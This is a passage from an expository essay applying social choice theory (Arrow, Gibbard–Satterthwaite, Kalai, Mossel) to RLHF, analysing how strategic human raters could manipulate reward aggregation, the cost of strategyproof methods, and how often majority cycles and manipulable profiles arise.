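Suppose a rule is strategyproof and every response can win. Then a winner keeps winning if raters change their rankings without moving any response from below it to above it. To see why, suppose the raters change their rankings one at a time, and one rater's change switches the winner from a to b. That rater must have preferred a to b in their old ranking, or they would have gained by submitting the new one. Since b hasn't moved above a, the rater still prefers a in their new ranking, and would now gain by submitting the old one.

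It follows that the rule never picks a response c when every rater prefers another response a. If it did, c would still win after we moved a to first place and c to second in every ranking. But a wins under some profile, and would keep winning if every rater moved it to first place, however they ranked the rest, so a, not c, must win under the rearranged rankings.

We can use the rule to build a collective ranking. For each pair of responses, we move both to the top of every rater's ranking, keep each rater's order of the two, and rank the one the rule picks above the other. The result for a pair depends only on how raters order that pair, so this ranking satisfies Arrow's independence condition. It also satisfies unanimity. It can't contain a cycle, because if we move three responses to the top together, the one that wins also beats each of the other two separately. Arrow's theorem then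 implies that one rater dictates the ranking. The original rule's winner always comes first in this ranking, so that rater always gets their favorite.

### Rules that use chance

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the theorem for rules without chance doesn't cover it. Gibbard (1977) studied rules that turn strict rankings into a probability for each option in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Whether a rater prefers one set of probabilities to another depends on how strongly they prefer some options to others, so Gibbard counted a rule as strategyproof only if no rater could raise their expected utility by lying, for any strengths of preference that fit their ranking.

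Some rules pass this test, such as drawing a rater at random and choosing that rater's favorite, or drawing two responses at random and holding a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this type is a random mixture of rules in which only one rater counts and rules that choose between two fixed responses. The rater who counts doesn't always have to get their favorite, since a rule could give them their first choice 60% of the time and their second choice 40%. But if there are at least three responses, and the rule must never choose one when every rater prefers another, the only strategyproof rules are random mixtures of dictatorships.

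Gibbard considered such mixtures grossly defective. One defect is that they tend to miss compromises. Suppose two raters each value their own favorite at 1, the other's favorite at 0 and a third response at 0.9. Choosing a randomly drawn rater's favorite gives each of them 0.5 on average, while the third response would give both 0.9.

Fitting a reward model in the standard way comes close to drawing a rater at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies models that repeatedly choose between two options, when everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same features. Suppose each rater answers consistently and supplies the same share of the verdicts on every pair. If a model picked options with the probabilities given by the best linear fit, on the same mix of pairs, its choices would have the same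 average features as the raters' own. Every rater would then get the same expected reward as if a randomly drawn rater decided, so raters would have no reason to lie to the model. The incentive to lie appears when reinforcement learning makes the model almost always choose an option whose reward is only modestly higher.

### How one rater can steer training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods designed for raters who disagree. Both estimate rewards for different raters and then combine them. One maximises the raters' average reward, and the other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the reward of whoever is worst off. A strategic rater answers the comparisons as if they weighted the features differently than they really do.

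In their example for the first method, rater 1 cares only about one feature, say detail, and rater 2 only about another, say warmth. Response a scores 0.5 on both, while response b scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The total reward is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the method chooses a. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the reported total falls to 0.5 for a and stays at 0.75 for b. The method then chooses b, and rater 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if rater 2 gives both features a weight of 0.5, because rater 1's reported reward for a is then 0.

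One liar can also eliminate nearly all the reward available to the group. Take 11 raters whose weights can't exceed 1. Ten care only about detail, with a weight of 0.1 each, and the last cares only about warmth, with a weight of 1. Response a has 0.99 of detail and no warmth. Response b has no detail, 0.01 of warmth and a score of 1 for emoji, which nobody cares about. The honest totals are 0.99 for a and 0.01 for b. If the last rater claims to care only about emoji, with a weight of 1, b's reported total becomes 1 and b wins. The liar gains 0.01, while the group's total reward falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that the group's share of the best possible reward can be arbitrarily close to zero.

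The damage per person is more limited. The method chose b because its reported total was higher, so the other raters together can't lose more than the liar claims to gain. If the method caps the weights, it also caps that claimed gain, and the loss averaged over k raters shrinks in proportion to 1/k. (The proof states the loss as a total, although the paper defines welfare as an average.) A single rater can eliminate most of the group's reward only if the others' preferences are weak, as they are here, or largely cancel out.

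### The price of strategyproofness

A strategyproof method, which no rater can manipulate, would avoid these losses but could cause others. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that when rewards run from 0 to 1, any strategyproof method for k raters can fall short of the best average reward by at least (k − 1)/k, however much data it has. In the worst case, it therefore achieves at most 1/k of the optimum.

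The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. It uses one prompt and at least four responses, and gives each response its own feature so that raters' weights can express any scores. It then translates each rater's ranking into rewards: 1 for the favorite, just under 1 for the second choice, and close to 0 for the rest, in ranked order. The response that the training method selects wins the vote. If no rater can gain by lying under the training method, none can gain by lying under this voting rule, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

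The rule must therefore have at most two possible winners or be a dictatorship. If only two responses can win, the raters might all share the same first and second choices, neither of which can win, and they would get almost no reward. If the rule is a dictatorship, suppose the dictator's favorite is everyone else's last choice and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite. The rule picks the dictator's favorite, which gives an average reward of 1/k, although the dictator's second choice would have given almost 1.

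With 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, a strategyproof method could guarantee at most 2.5% of the optimum. A dictator whose tastes resembled other people's would do far better.

The argument is weaker for methods that choose at random. The preprint's proof uses raters who each have a different favorite but share a second choice that they like almost as much. If the method always picks a randomly drawn rater's favorite, it never picks the shared response, and the average reward is about 1/k. But Gibbard's theorem also allows a rule that picks the drawn rater's first or second choice with equal probability, which picks the shared response half the time. Giving each rater many favorites of their own, all ranked above the shared response, would repair the example, since a strategyproof one-rater rule can't systematically favor low-ranked responses over higher ones.

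A second gap is harder to close. Gibbard's theorem covers rules that use only rankings and are strategyproof however strong the raters' preferences are. A training method can also respond to the strength of preferences, and the voting rule built from it is known to be strategyproof only for raters with the particular rewards used in the translation. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that describing all the strategyproof rules for raters who maximise expected utility is a long-standing open problem. This argument therefore establishes the bound only for methods that settle on one response, though the bound is plausible for the rest.

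### The median method

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that, under an extra assumption, limits how much a rater can gain by lying. The developer fits a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons, takes the median weight on each feature, and trains the model to maximise the reward these medians define. To allow for estimation error, the developer considers all the weights reasonably consistent with each rater's data and trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable combination.

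The assumption is that the average features the model can achieve fill a box, meaning the developer can push warmth to its highest or lowest possible average without restricting detail. The best model then depends only on the sign of each median weight, so it is as warm as possible if the median rater likes warmth and as cold as possible otherwise. Each feature is decided by a separate majority vote between two extremes, a simple case of what economists call voting by issues. If the developer knows the reported weights exactly, lying about a sign can only hurt the liar, and exaggerating has no effect. The emoji trick fails because 10 of the 11 raters have a weight of zero on emoji, so the median is also zero.

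Without the box, a rater can manipulate the median. Suppose the model can choose only between responses a and b from the first example, with features (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0).

| | Detail | Warmth | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.4 | b |
| Rater 2 | 0.2 | 1 | a |
| Rater 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | b |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 | a |

The medians select a, although two of the three raters prefer b. If rater 1 reports a warmth weight of 0.1, the median for warmth drops to 0.1 and b wins.

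Real responses are unlikely to fill a box, because features conflict. For example, a model can't make an answer both as short and as thorough as possible. The proof of the (k − 1)/k bound also depends on such a conflict, because its average features are the probabilities of the different responses, which must add up to one. The box assumption therefore excludes the cases in which strategyproof methods perform so poorly.

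Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can flip a sign. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most that a rater can gain by lying is

C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of pairs that the rater judged, and κ is larger when those pairs say little about some of the models that training could produce. Quadrupling n roughly halves the limit. But the constant C includes a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and is about 150 if they can reach 5. With 768 features, the number in the experiment by Nasipuri and colleagues, each rater would have to judge about 77,000 pairs just to bring √(d/n) down to 0.1. At realistic amounts of data, the guarantee says very little about how much a rater could gain.

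Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the best possible average reward as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. This requires the median weight to approach the average weight, which their proof wrongly assumes always happens. Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of 0.1 on warmth and 40% have a weight of −1. The median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34. However many raters there were, the method would make the model as warm as possible, even though a cold model would have a higher average reward. The claim does hold if raters' weights are spread symmetrically around the average.

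### Rules that produce a whole ranking

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about choosing one response, but a reward model ranks all the responses it scores. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) proves a similar theorem for rules that combine raters' strict rankings into a strict collective ranking. It assumes raters want the collective ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. Under this assumption, no such rule can treat raters alike, respect unanimity and be strategyproof if there are at least five responses and an even number of raters, or four responses and a number of raters divisible by four.

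The proof relies on a computer search. For two raters and five responses, Lederer wrote the three requirements as a logical formula with about 59 million clauses, and a program showed that the formula cannot be satisfied. A second search covered four raters and four responses, and a short argument extends both results to larger cases. The proof checker Isabelle has verified the whole theorem.

The restriction to certain numbers of raters is partly necessary, because the search found rules that meet all three requirements with four responses and three or five raters. With at least five responses and any odd number of raters from three up, no rule can meet the three requirements and also respect preferences that all but one rater share. With three or fewer responses, the Kemeny rule meets every requirement. The impossibility also depends on requiring the rule to treat raters alike, because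 some strategyproof rules respect unanimity without having a dictator.

The assumption about what raters want doesn't fit RLHF very well. Under it, a disagreement about the two worst responses matters as much as one about the two best, but after reinforcement learning the model mostly writes the highest-scoring responses. A rater who cares about the model's behavior should therefore care mainly about the top of the ranking. If only the top place matters, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. Lederer leaves open whether some weighting between these extremes would allow an attractive strategyproof rule.

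### Would raters do this?

A rater can exploit a manipulable method only if they care about the finished model, know which lie will help, and have enough influence for the lie to matter. The literature on strategic raters tends to rely on arguments from incentives, which give reason to expect some lying but don't show how many raters lie. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists strategic and ideologically motivated raters alongside inattentive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that raters are strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, and cites a theoretical result that pooling by Borda score can reward misreporting.

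Paid contractors seem to have little motive to steer a model. They judge responses to strangers' prompts, and their pay depends on finishing tasks and keeping the job. The contractor in Cox's report who deliberately picked the worst response was strategic in the theorem's sense only if they expected to prefer the resulting model. Other contractors may have no real preference to misreport, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

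Ordinary users have a clearer motive, because they use the model themselves. On a subject like party X, some would also want to change what other people are told. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a check on feedback from unvetted users. The developer shows them responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and gives more weight to users who prefer the stronger model's responses. This should catch careless users, but it could also discount people who sincerely like the weaker model's style. It also wouldn't necessarily catch someone who lies only about politics.

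Raters' limited knowledge is a bigger obstacle to strategic lying. In Mossel's example, rater 2 has to know rater 1's ranking, because if it were a, d, b, c, the same lie would change the winner from a to d, which rater 2 likes less. Raters seldom see one another's judgments, and they may not know how the developer combines them. Lederer notes that learning other people's preferences and working out a successful lie may take more effort than the lie is worth.

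A rater's influence depends on how the developer collects the data. In profile 1 of the front-door example, the 55 raters who preferred blue could have put it ahead of red only if at least 36 of them had pretended to prefer green to red. But most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater each, so if few prompts concern some topic, one person may supply much of the evidence about it.

Developers could also use payments to encourage honesty. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charging each rater for the harm their report does to the other raters, which makes honest reporting the best choice whatever the others do. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because raters now care about money as well as the chosen response. Most RLHF pipelines have no such charges, and contractors might not accept work that could cost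 them money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adds that payment schemes mostly deal with a single round of feedback, whereas people who rate responses repeatedly have more opportunities to misreport now to gain influence later.

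## Raters with random rankings: how often aggregation fails

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantee only that some preference profile leads to a failure, such as a cycle or an incentive for a rater to lie. Forty raters can rank three responses in 6⁴⁰ ways, or about 10³¹, even without ties. If only one of those profiles led to a failure, developers could ignore both theorems. Since the early 2000s, mathematicians have been proving lower bounds on the share of profiles that do.

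Most of these results assume that each rater picks a ranking at random, independently of the other raters, with every ranking equally likely. Social choice theorists call this model "impartial culture". It makes all profiles equally likely, so a probability is a share of the profiles. Nobody offers it as a description of real people. *Probabilistic View of Voting, Paradoxes, and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2021) uses it because cycles seem more likely when no option has an advantage.

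### Kalai's formula for three responses

Suppose a developer orders each pair of responses by applying one rule f, such as majority voting, to the raters' opinions on that pair alone. This guarantees Arrow's independence condition but allows cycles. With three responses a, b and c, each rater answers three questions: is a better than b, is b better than c, and is c better than a? A yes counts as 1 and a no as −1. A rater with a consistent ranking never gives the same answer to all three, which leaves six possible sets of answers, one for each ranking. The group's result is a cycle exactly when f gives the same answer to all three questions.

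Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*, gave a formula for the chance of avoiding a cycle:

P(transitive result) = 3/4 − 3/4 × Stab(f)

Here Stab(f) is the noise stability of f at −1/3. Noise stability measures how rarely errors in recording votes change a group's decision. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (O'Donnell, 2014) explains it with a faulty voting machine. People vote yes or no at random, and the machine flips each vote with probability δ. The noise stability at ρ = 1 − 2δ is the chance that the errors leave the result unchanged minus the chance that they change it. If the machine flips one vote in ten, ρ is 0.8, and a dictator's decision changes 10% of the time, so its stability is 0.8. A majority decision among very many voters changes about 20% of the time, because random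 votes usually leave the two sides close together, so its stability is about 0.59.

At ρ = −1/3, the machine flips two votes in three. In Kalai's formula, the flips come from the raters' own rankings instead of a machine. Of the six possible rankings of a, b and c, three put a above b, and only one of those three also puts b above c. A rater who says yes to "is a better than b" therefore says no to "is b better than c" two times in three.

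If the group's three results are x, y and z, then (xy + yz + xz + 1)/4 is 1 when all three are the same and 0 otherwise. Each product averages Stab(f), so the chance of a cycle is 1/4 + 3/4 × Stab(f). A rule whose three results were independent would have a stability of zero and produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

| Rule for each pair | Noise stability at −1/3 | Chance of a transitive result |
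|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | −1/3 | 1 |
| Majority of 3 raters | −7/27 | 17/18, about 0.944 |
| Majority of 5 raters | −0.241 | 0.931 |
| Majority of very many raters | −0.216 | 0.912 |
| Majority of many large groups' majorities | −0.139 | 0.854 |

Under a dictatorship, the group's answer flips whenever the dictator's does, so the stability is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and cycles never occur. For three raters, we can check the formula by counting. The majorities form a cycle when the raters hold the three rankings from the necklace example, or the reverse of those three, in any order. This happens in 12 of the 216 profiles, or 1 in 18. With very many raters, the majority margins on two of the questions are approximately normally distributed with a correlation of −1/3, and the stability approaches 1 − (2/π) arccos(−1/3). Guilbaud published this calculation in 1952.

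The last row of the table resembles an electoral college. A developer who took the majority verdict in each of many equally large countries, and then the majority of those verdicts, would get cycles in about 15% of profiles instead of 9%.

The formula also gives a short proof of Arrow's theorem for rules of this kind. Any such rule can be written as a sum of products of votes. For three raters with votes x₁, x₂ and x₃, the majority is

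½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The stability is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by −1/3 once for every vote in its term. Here it is 3 × ¼ × (−1/3) + ¼ × (−1/27) = −7/27. The squares always add up to 1, so the stability can't fall below −1/3, and it reaches −1/3 only if every term contains a single vote. The only such rules are dictatorships, which always copy or always reverse one rater's vote. Kalai also proved that if cycles occur in a share δ of profiles, the rule agrees with one of these dictatorships on all but a constant multiple of δ of the possible combinations of votes.

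If no rater has more than a tiny chance of deciding a pair, majority voting is essentially the best a developer can do to avoid cycles. This is the "Majority Is Stablest" theorem. O'Donnell writes that Khot and colleagues conjectured it in 2004 because they needed it for a problem in computer science. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved it a year later. So in this model, any pairwise rule that spreads influence thinly over a large group produces cycles in at least about 8.8% of profiles.

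### Rules that almost never produce a cycle

Kalai's formula assumes the same rule for every pair, but Arrow's independence allows different rules. A developer could always rank a response with instructions for making a weapon last, and let the majority order the other two. This never produces a cycle, and it has no dictator. (It can violate unanimity, if every rater happens to like the dangerous response best.)

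*Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (Mossel, 2009) lists every rule that satisfies independence and always gives a transitive ranking, assuming no ties. Each rule sorts the responses into groups and always ranks the groups in the same order. Within a group of two, it can use any method that can put either response first. Within a group of three or more, it must copy or reverse one rater's ranking.

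The key step in the proof shows that a cycle can occur when rater 1 can decide a against b and rater 2 can decide b against c. For each of these pairs, fix everyone else's answers so that that pair's rater has the deciding vote. On c against a, let rater 1 give the opposite of their answer on b against c, and let everyone else give the opposite of their answer on a against b. Then nobody gives the same answer to all three questions, however raters 1 and 2 cast their deciding votes. Those two votes can therefore make the first two results match the third, which creates a cycle.

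*A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) shows that a rule that satisfies independence and nearly always gives a transitive ranking must be close to one of the rules on that list. For any number of responses k and any ε above zero, there is a δ above zero such that if the rule gives an intransitive result in less than a share δ of profiles, it differs from some rule on the list in less than a share k²ε of them. The same δ works for any number of raters, so adding raters doesn't remove the problem. The proof strengthens the argument about deciding votes by showing that if two raters each have a reasonable chance of deciding a different pair, cycles can't be very rare. Where no rater has much influence, the proof uses the Majority Is Stablest theorem.

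The theorem's lower bound on the failure rate, δ, is far too small to be useful in practice. Mossel's δ is exp(−C/ε²¹), where C is an unspecified constant. With three responses, the conclusion is empty unless ε is below 1/9, which makes 1/ε²¹ more than 10²⁰. At least one of the 6ⁿ profiles for n raters must fail, and unless C is tiny, this fact alone gives a better bound for any number of raters a developer could hire. Mossel also proved a bound that depends on the number of raters and is stronger for small groups. With 40 raters and three responses, a rule that differs from everything on the list in more than 10% of profiles must produce cycles in at least 6 profiles in 10¹⁶.

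Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, found the right relationship between the two quantities. If a rule satisfies independence and gives an intransitive result in at most

C × (ε/k²)³

of profiles, it differs from some rule on the list in at most ε of them. The cube can't be improved, apart from logarithmic factors. To see why, consider a rule that always ranks b above a. It also ranks b above c and c above a, unless a large majority disagrees, and it sets each threshold so that this happens in a share ε of profiles. A cycle requires both large majorities at once, one for c over b and one for a over c. Raters who hold one of these opinions are less likely to hold the other, so the two majorities coincide in only about ε³ of profiles. With ε at 1%, that is a few profiles in a million.

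This example gets close to the list by almost fixing the order of some pairs. Keller proves a stronger bound for rules that don't do this. If every pair's rule is at least ε away from both a fixed order and a dictatorship, the share of intransitive results is at least roughly ε^(9/8) for small ε. The constants in Keller's bounds are extremely small because the proof uses Mossel's theorem for some cases. For a particular rule such as majority voting, a direct calculation like Guilbaud's is much more informative.

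### How often a lie pays

Similar results hold for rules that choose one response. A profile is manipulable if at least one rater could get a response they prefer by misreporting their ranking. For these rules, the distance ε is the share of profiles on which we would have to change the winner to turn the rule into one of the exceptions to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such as a dictatorship or a rule with only two possible winners.

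*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proved the earliest general bound, first presented in 2008. The bound is on how often a randomly chosen rater prefers the new winner after their ranking is replaced with a random one. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extended the work to four or more responses, but only for neutral rules, which treat all responses alike. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed that restriction. In the table, n is the number of raters, k is the number of responses, and C and C′ are constants.

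| Source | Responses | Rules covered | What the bound limits | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | all | chance that a random lie pays | Cε⁶/n |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | neutral | chance that a random lie pays | C′ε²/n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | neutral | share of manipulable profiles | ε²/(10⁴n³k³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | all | share of manipulable profiles | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶) |

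Neutrality matters because developers often rule out some responses in advance. Mossel and Rácz give the example of a search engine in child-safe mode, which can't put a page with adult content first no matter how its sources rank the pages. Ties can also make neutrality impossible. Suppose two raters disagree about two responses. A rule that doesn't use chance has to choose one response. If it treats the raters alike, it must choose the same response when they swap opinions, so it favors that response.

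All these bounds shrink as the number of raters, n, grows. Some shrinkage is unavoidable because, under plurality rule, one rater can change the winner only if the leading responses are tied or almost tied, which happens in a share of profiles at most proportional to 1/√n. But the bounds shrink much faster than that. For 40 raters, four responses and an ε of 0.5, the bound from Isaksson and colleagues is about 3 profiles in 10²⁸. With three responses and fewer than about 370 raters, the bound from Mossel and Rácz is weaker than the bound we get from counting a single manipulable profile. They state that their bounds aren't tight and that they didn't try to optimise them.

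For a Bradley–Terry fit with free scores, we can directly estimate how often a rater could gain by lying. The fit ranks responses by Borda score, and with three responses a rater who lies can widen the gap between two totals by at most one point. A rater can therefore gain only when the top two responses are tied, or when the runner-up is one point behind and would win a tie. If the developer breaks ties in a fixed order, this happens in about 0.85/√n of profiles with n raters, or roughly 13% with 40 raters and 2.7% with 1,000. These rates are far higher than the general bounds, though they count a profile as manipulable even if only one rater could gain.

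In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed protecting voting rules by making a successful lie hard to compute. Others showed that for some rules, finding a useful lie is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is likely to work in every case. The quantitative theorems weaken this defence because they show that random lies succeed too often. Isaksson and colleagues prove that shuffling four neighbouring responses in one rater's ranking works often enough that a program able to test lies against the rule would find a useful one in a reasonable number of attempts. Friedgut and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle the matter, because real votes aren't uniformly random and perhaps only a few voters can find a useful lie.

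### Dependence on a third response

The bounds on cycles apply to methods that predict the preference on each pair separately, as in Nash learning from human feedback. They can't measure the failures of a Bradley–Terry reward model, because its rewards always form a transitive ranking. A Bradley–Terry fit instead violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which all the rules in the theorems of Kalai, Mossel and Keller satisfy.

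The proof by Friedgut and colleagues contains a more suitable measure. They draw a random profile, keep each rater's preference between a and b, and redraw at random where each rater places c. They prove that the probability that this changes the winner from a to b is at most six times the sum, over all raters, of the probability that a random lie benefits that rater. So if a third response often affects the choice between two others, random lies must benefit raters fairly often. This quantifies Iain McLean's argument that rules without independence are easy to manipulate.

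The same idea applies to the order of two rewards. With three responses, each rater contributes one point to the Borda difference between a and b if c is above or below both, and two points if c is between them. If we redraw c's position in each ranking, the new total difference has a correlation of 8/9 with the old one. With many raters, the two totals have opposite signs in a share arccos(8/9)/π of profiles, or about 15%. In this model, a Bradley–Terry fit therefore reverses the order of a and b that often, even though no rater has changed their mind about which is better. The figure rises to about 24% with ten responses and approaches 27% as the number of responses grows.

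The fit also overrules majorities more often than necessary. With three responses, it orders a pair against the majority about 10.8% of the time. A ranking has to overrule a majority only when the majorities form a cycle, which happens in 8.8% of profiles. Overruling one of the three pairs in each of those profiles would be enough, which comes to about 2.9% of all pairs.

These reversals would usually have little effect on the trained model. When every rater's ranking is random, the population has no overall preference, so the rewards are nearly equal. With 1,000 raters and three responses, a typical reward difference between two responses is about 0.06. If the language model starts out writing both equally often, ideal training with β at 5 makes one only about 1.35 times as likely as the other. Reversals matter much more when raters have definite tastes, as in the front-door example.

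Real rankings give some idea of how much third options matter when rankings are not random. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,070 Scottish local elections in which voters ranked the candidates. They removed one candidate at a time, recomputed the result, and counted how many pairs of remaining candidates changed places. A score of 1 means that no pair ever changed places. This tests stability when options are added or removed, not Arrow's independence itself. Of the five rules they compared, the Borda count most often had the highest score. It also did best on profiles they generated with a Bradley–Terry-type model.

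In one ward with five candidates, the Borda count scored 0.93, plurality 0.80, and single transferable vote, the system Scotland uses, 0.73. Borda's score corresponds to two changes of order out of a possible 30. Under impartial culture with many voters, the Borda count would score about 0.94 with five candidates, so it was no more stable with that ward's real voters than it would be with random ones. One ward is weak evidence, and Scottish voters often rank only a few candidates, whereas the random model assumes complete rankings.

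### Raters who aren't independent

Raters who read the same guidelines, or share a culture, don't form their opinions independently. Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, study what happens when raters influence one another. They keep each rater equally likely to have any of the six rankings of three responses, but they make profiles in which raters agree more probable. A number s controls how strongly. If every rater influences every other equally, the chance that majority voting avoids a cycle approaches

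(3/2π) × arccos(3 / (4s − 9))

as the number of raters grows, for s below 3/4. With s at zero, this is Guilbaud's 91.2%. At 0.5 it is about 96%, and it reaches 100% as s approaches 3/4. Above that point, the chance of a cycle falls exponentially with the number of raters. Below it, a version of the quantitative Arrow theorem still holds, so no rule that satisfies independence can make cycles vanishingly rare without coming close to a dictatorship or to always ranking the same response at the top or bottom.

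Influence within small groups has a much smaller effect. Koehler and Mossel also consider raters who come in pairs and influence only their partner. As that influence grows, the chance of avoiding a cycle rises from 91.2% to about 92.9%, then falls back to 91.2%. It falls back because two raters who always agree count as one, so the group behaves like half as many independent raters.

Correlation can also make cycles much more common than among independent raters. Suppose a coin toss for each prompt decides whether all the raters draw their rankings at random from the three in the necklace example or from their reversals. Each rater alone is still equally likely to have any of the six rankings. But about two thirds of a large group will support each step of a cycle whichever way the coin lands, so majority voting almost always produces one.

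Independent raters can also lean the same way. Koehler and Mossel note that the quantitative Arrow theorem extends to independent raters who all draw from the same uneven distribution of rankings, as long as every ranking has some chance of being drawn. But if 60% of the population prefers a to b, 60% prefers b to c and 60% prefers a to c, a large group's majorities will almost always give the ranking a, b, c. Majority voting is then very close to a rule that always gives that ranking, which is one of the rules on Mossel's list, so the theorem allows cycles to be extremely rare.

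People who rate responses for AI developers seem to share leanings. Two raters with random rankings would agree on half of all pairs, but OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. Four random raters would split on seven pairs in eight, but Zhang and colleagues found raters divided on about 39% of the MultiPref pairs they counted. If every pair had the same split, 73% agreement would mean majorities of about 84%. Majorities that large can't form a cycle. Each rater's ranking can agree with at most two of a cycle's three steps, so the three majorities can't average more than two thirds. In practice, some pairs are split much more evenly than others, and cycles remain possible among those.

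## Many responses to one prompt: how likely are majority cycles

When raters rank three responses at random, large groups produce a majority cycle in about 9% of profiles. But a language model can write thousands of responses to one prompt, and every extra response adds ways for a cycle to form. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), by Liu, Long and colleagues, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, studies what happens as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward-based methods can't fully align a model with human preferences, but their theorems support a much weaker conclusion.

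### When some reward matches every majority

Liu and colleagues count a reward as capturing the raters' preferences if it is higher for a than for b whenever a majority prefers a to b. This test is lenient because only the order of the rewards matters. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

A cycle rules out a matching reward for the reason given in the necklace example. If there is no cycle, we can build the reward from the top down. Some response must be unbeaten, because otherwise we could keep moving from each response to one that beats it until we returned to one we had already visited, which would be a cycle. Without ties, the unbeaten response beats all the others. We give it the highest reward, set it aside and repeat with the rest.

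It is enough to look for cycles of three. Suppose majorities prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a. If a majority prefers c to a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If a majority instead prefers a to c, then a, c and d form one.

The theorem establishes when a suitable reward exists, but training may not find it. In profile 1 of the front-door example, the majority preferences have no cycle and rank blue first, then red, then green, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks red first.

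### Why a cycle becomes almost certain

To calculate how likely cycles are, Liu and colleagues assume that each rater independently draws a strict ranking of all the responses from the same Luce model. The model gives each response a positive weight. A rater picks a first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The paper distinguishes this model from the Plackett–Luce model, but the formula is the same. Equal weights make every ranking equally likely.

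They also assume that the number of raters, m, stays fixed at three or more while the number of responses, n, grows, and that all the weights stay between two fixed positive numbers, A and B. The chance of at least one cycle is then at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive and depend on m, A and B.

To see why, divide the responses into separate groups of three. In the Luce model, a rater's order within one group is independent of their order within another. Each group has at least some fixed minimum chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that none does shrinks exponentially as groups are added. With three raters and equal weights, a group forms a cycle with probability 1/18, so the chance that 100 groups contain no cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. This calculation ignores most of the possible triples. Ten responses contain 120 triples, and on average nearly seven of them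 form a cycle.

### Why an overall winner becomes unlikely

A cycle may involve only poor responses, in which case it hardly matters. Liu and colleagues therefore also study Condorcet winners. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by a majority. Under the same assumptions, the chance that one exists falls in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up.

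Suppose three raters rank n responses at random. A response is not the Condorcet winner if at least two raters prefer the same rival to it. If all three place the response about a fraction u of the way down their rankings, any given pair of raters will both prefer about nu² rivals to it. The response can plausibly win only if this number is around one or less, so u must be about 1/√n or smaller. The chance that all three raters rank the response that high is about n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the chance that a Condorcet winner exists is about n^(−1/2).

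The exponent is therefore −1/2 for three raters, −2/3 for five and −0.95 for 39, and it approaches −1 as the number of raters grows. Quadrupling the number of responses halves the chance of a winner when there are three raters and cuts it to nearly a quarter of its previous value when there are many.

For three raters with random rankings, the chance works out at about 2.8/√n when n is large. A winner exists 89% of the time with four responses, about 26% of the time with 100, and about 2.8% of the time with 10,000. Lisa Sauermann had already proved the rate for random rankings and odd numbers of raters in 2022. Liu and colleagues extend it to unequal weights, and their simulations match it. (Their explicit upper bound is much looser. Even for three raters with equal weights, it stays above 100% until there are about 10³⁰ responses.)

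The result also allows for some raters who don't fit the Luce model. If more than half the panel follows it, the rest can have any rankings, even coordinated ones, provided these are independent of the majority's. With five raters, one can depart from the model, and the chance of a winner still falls at least as fast as about n^(−1/3).

### Small panels and whole populations

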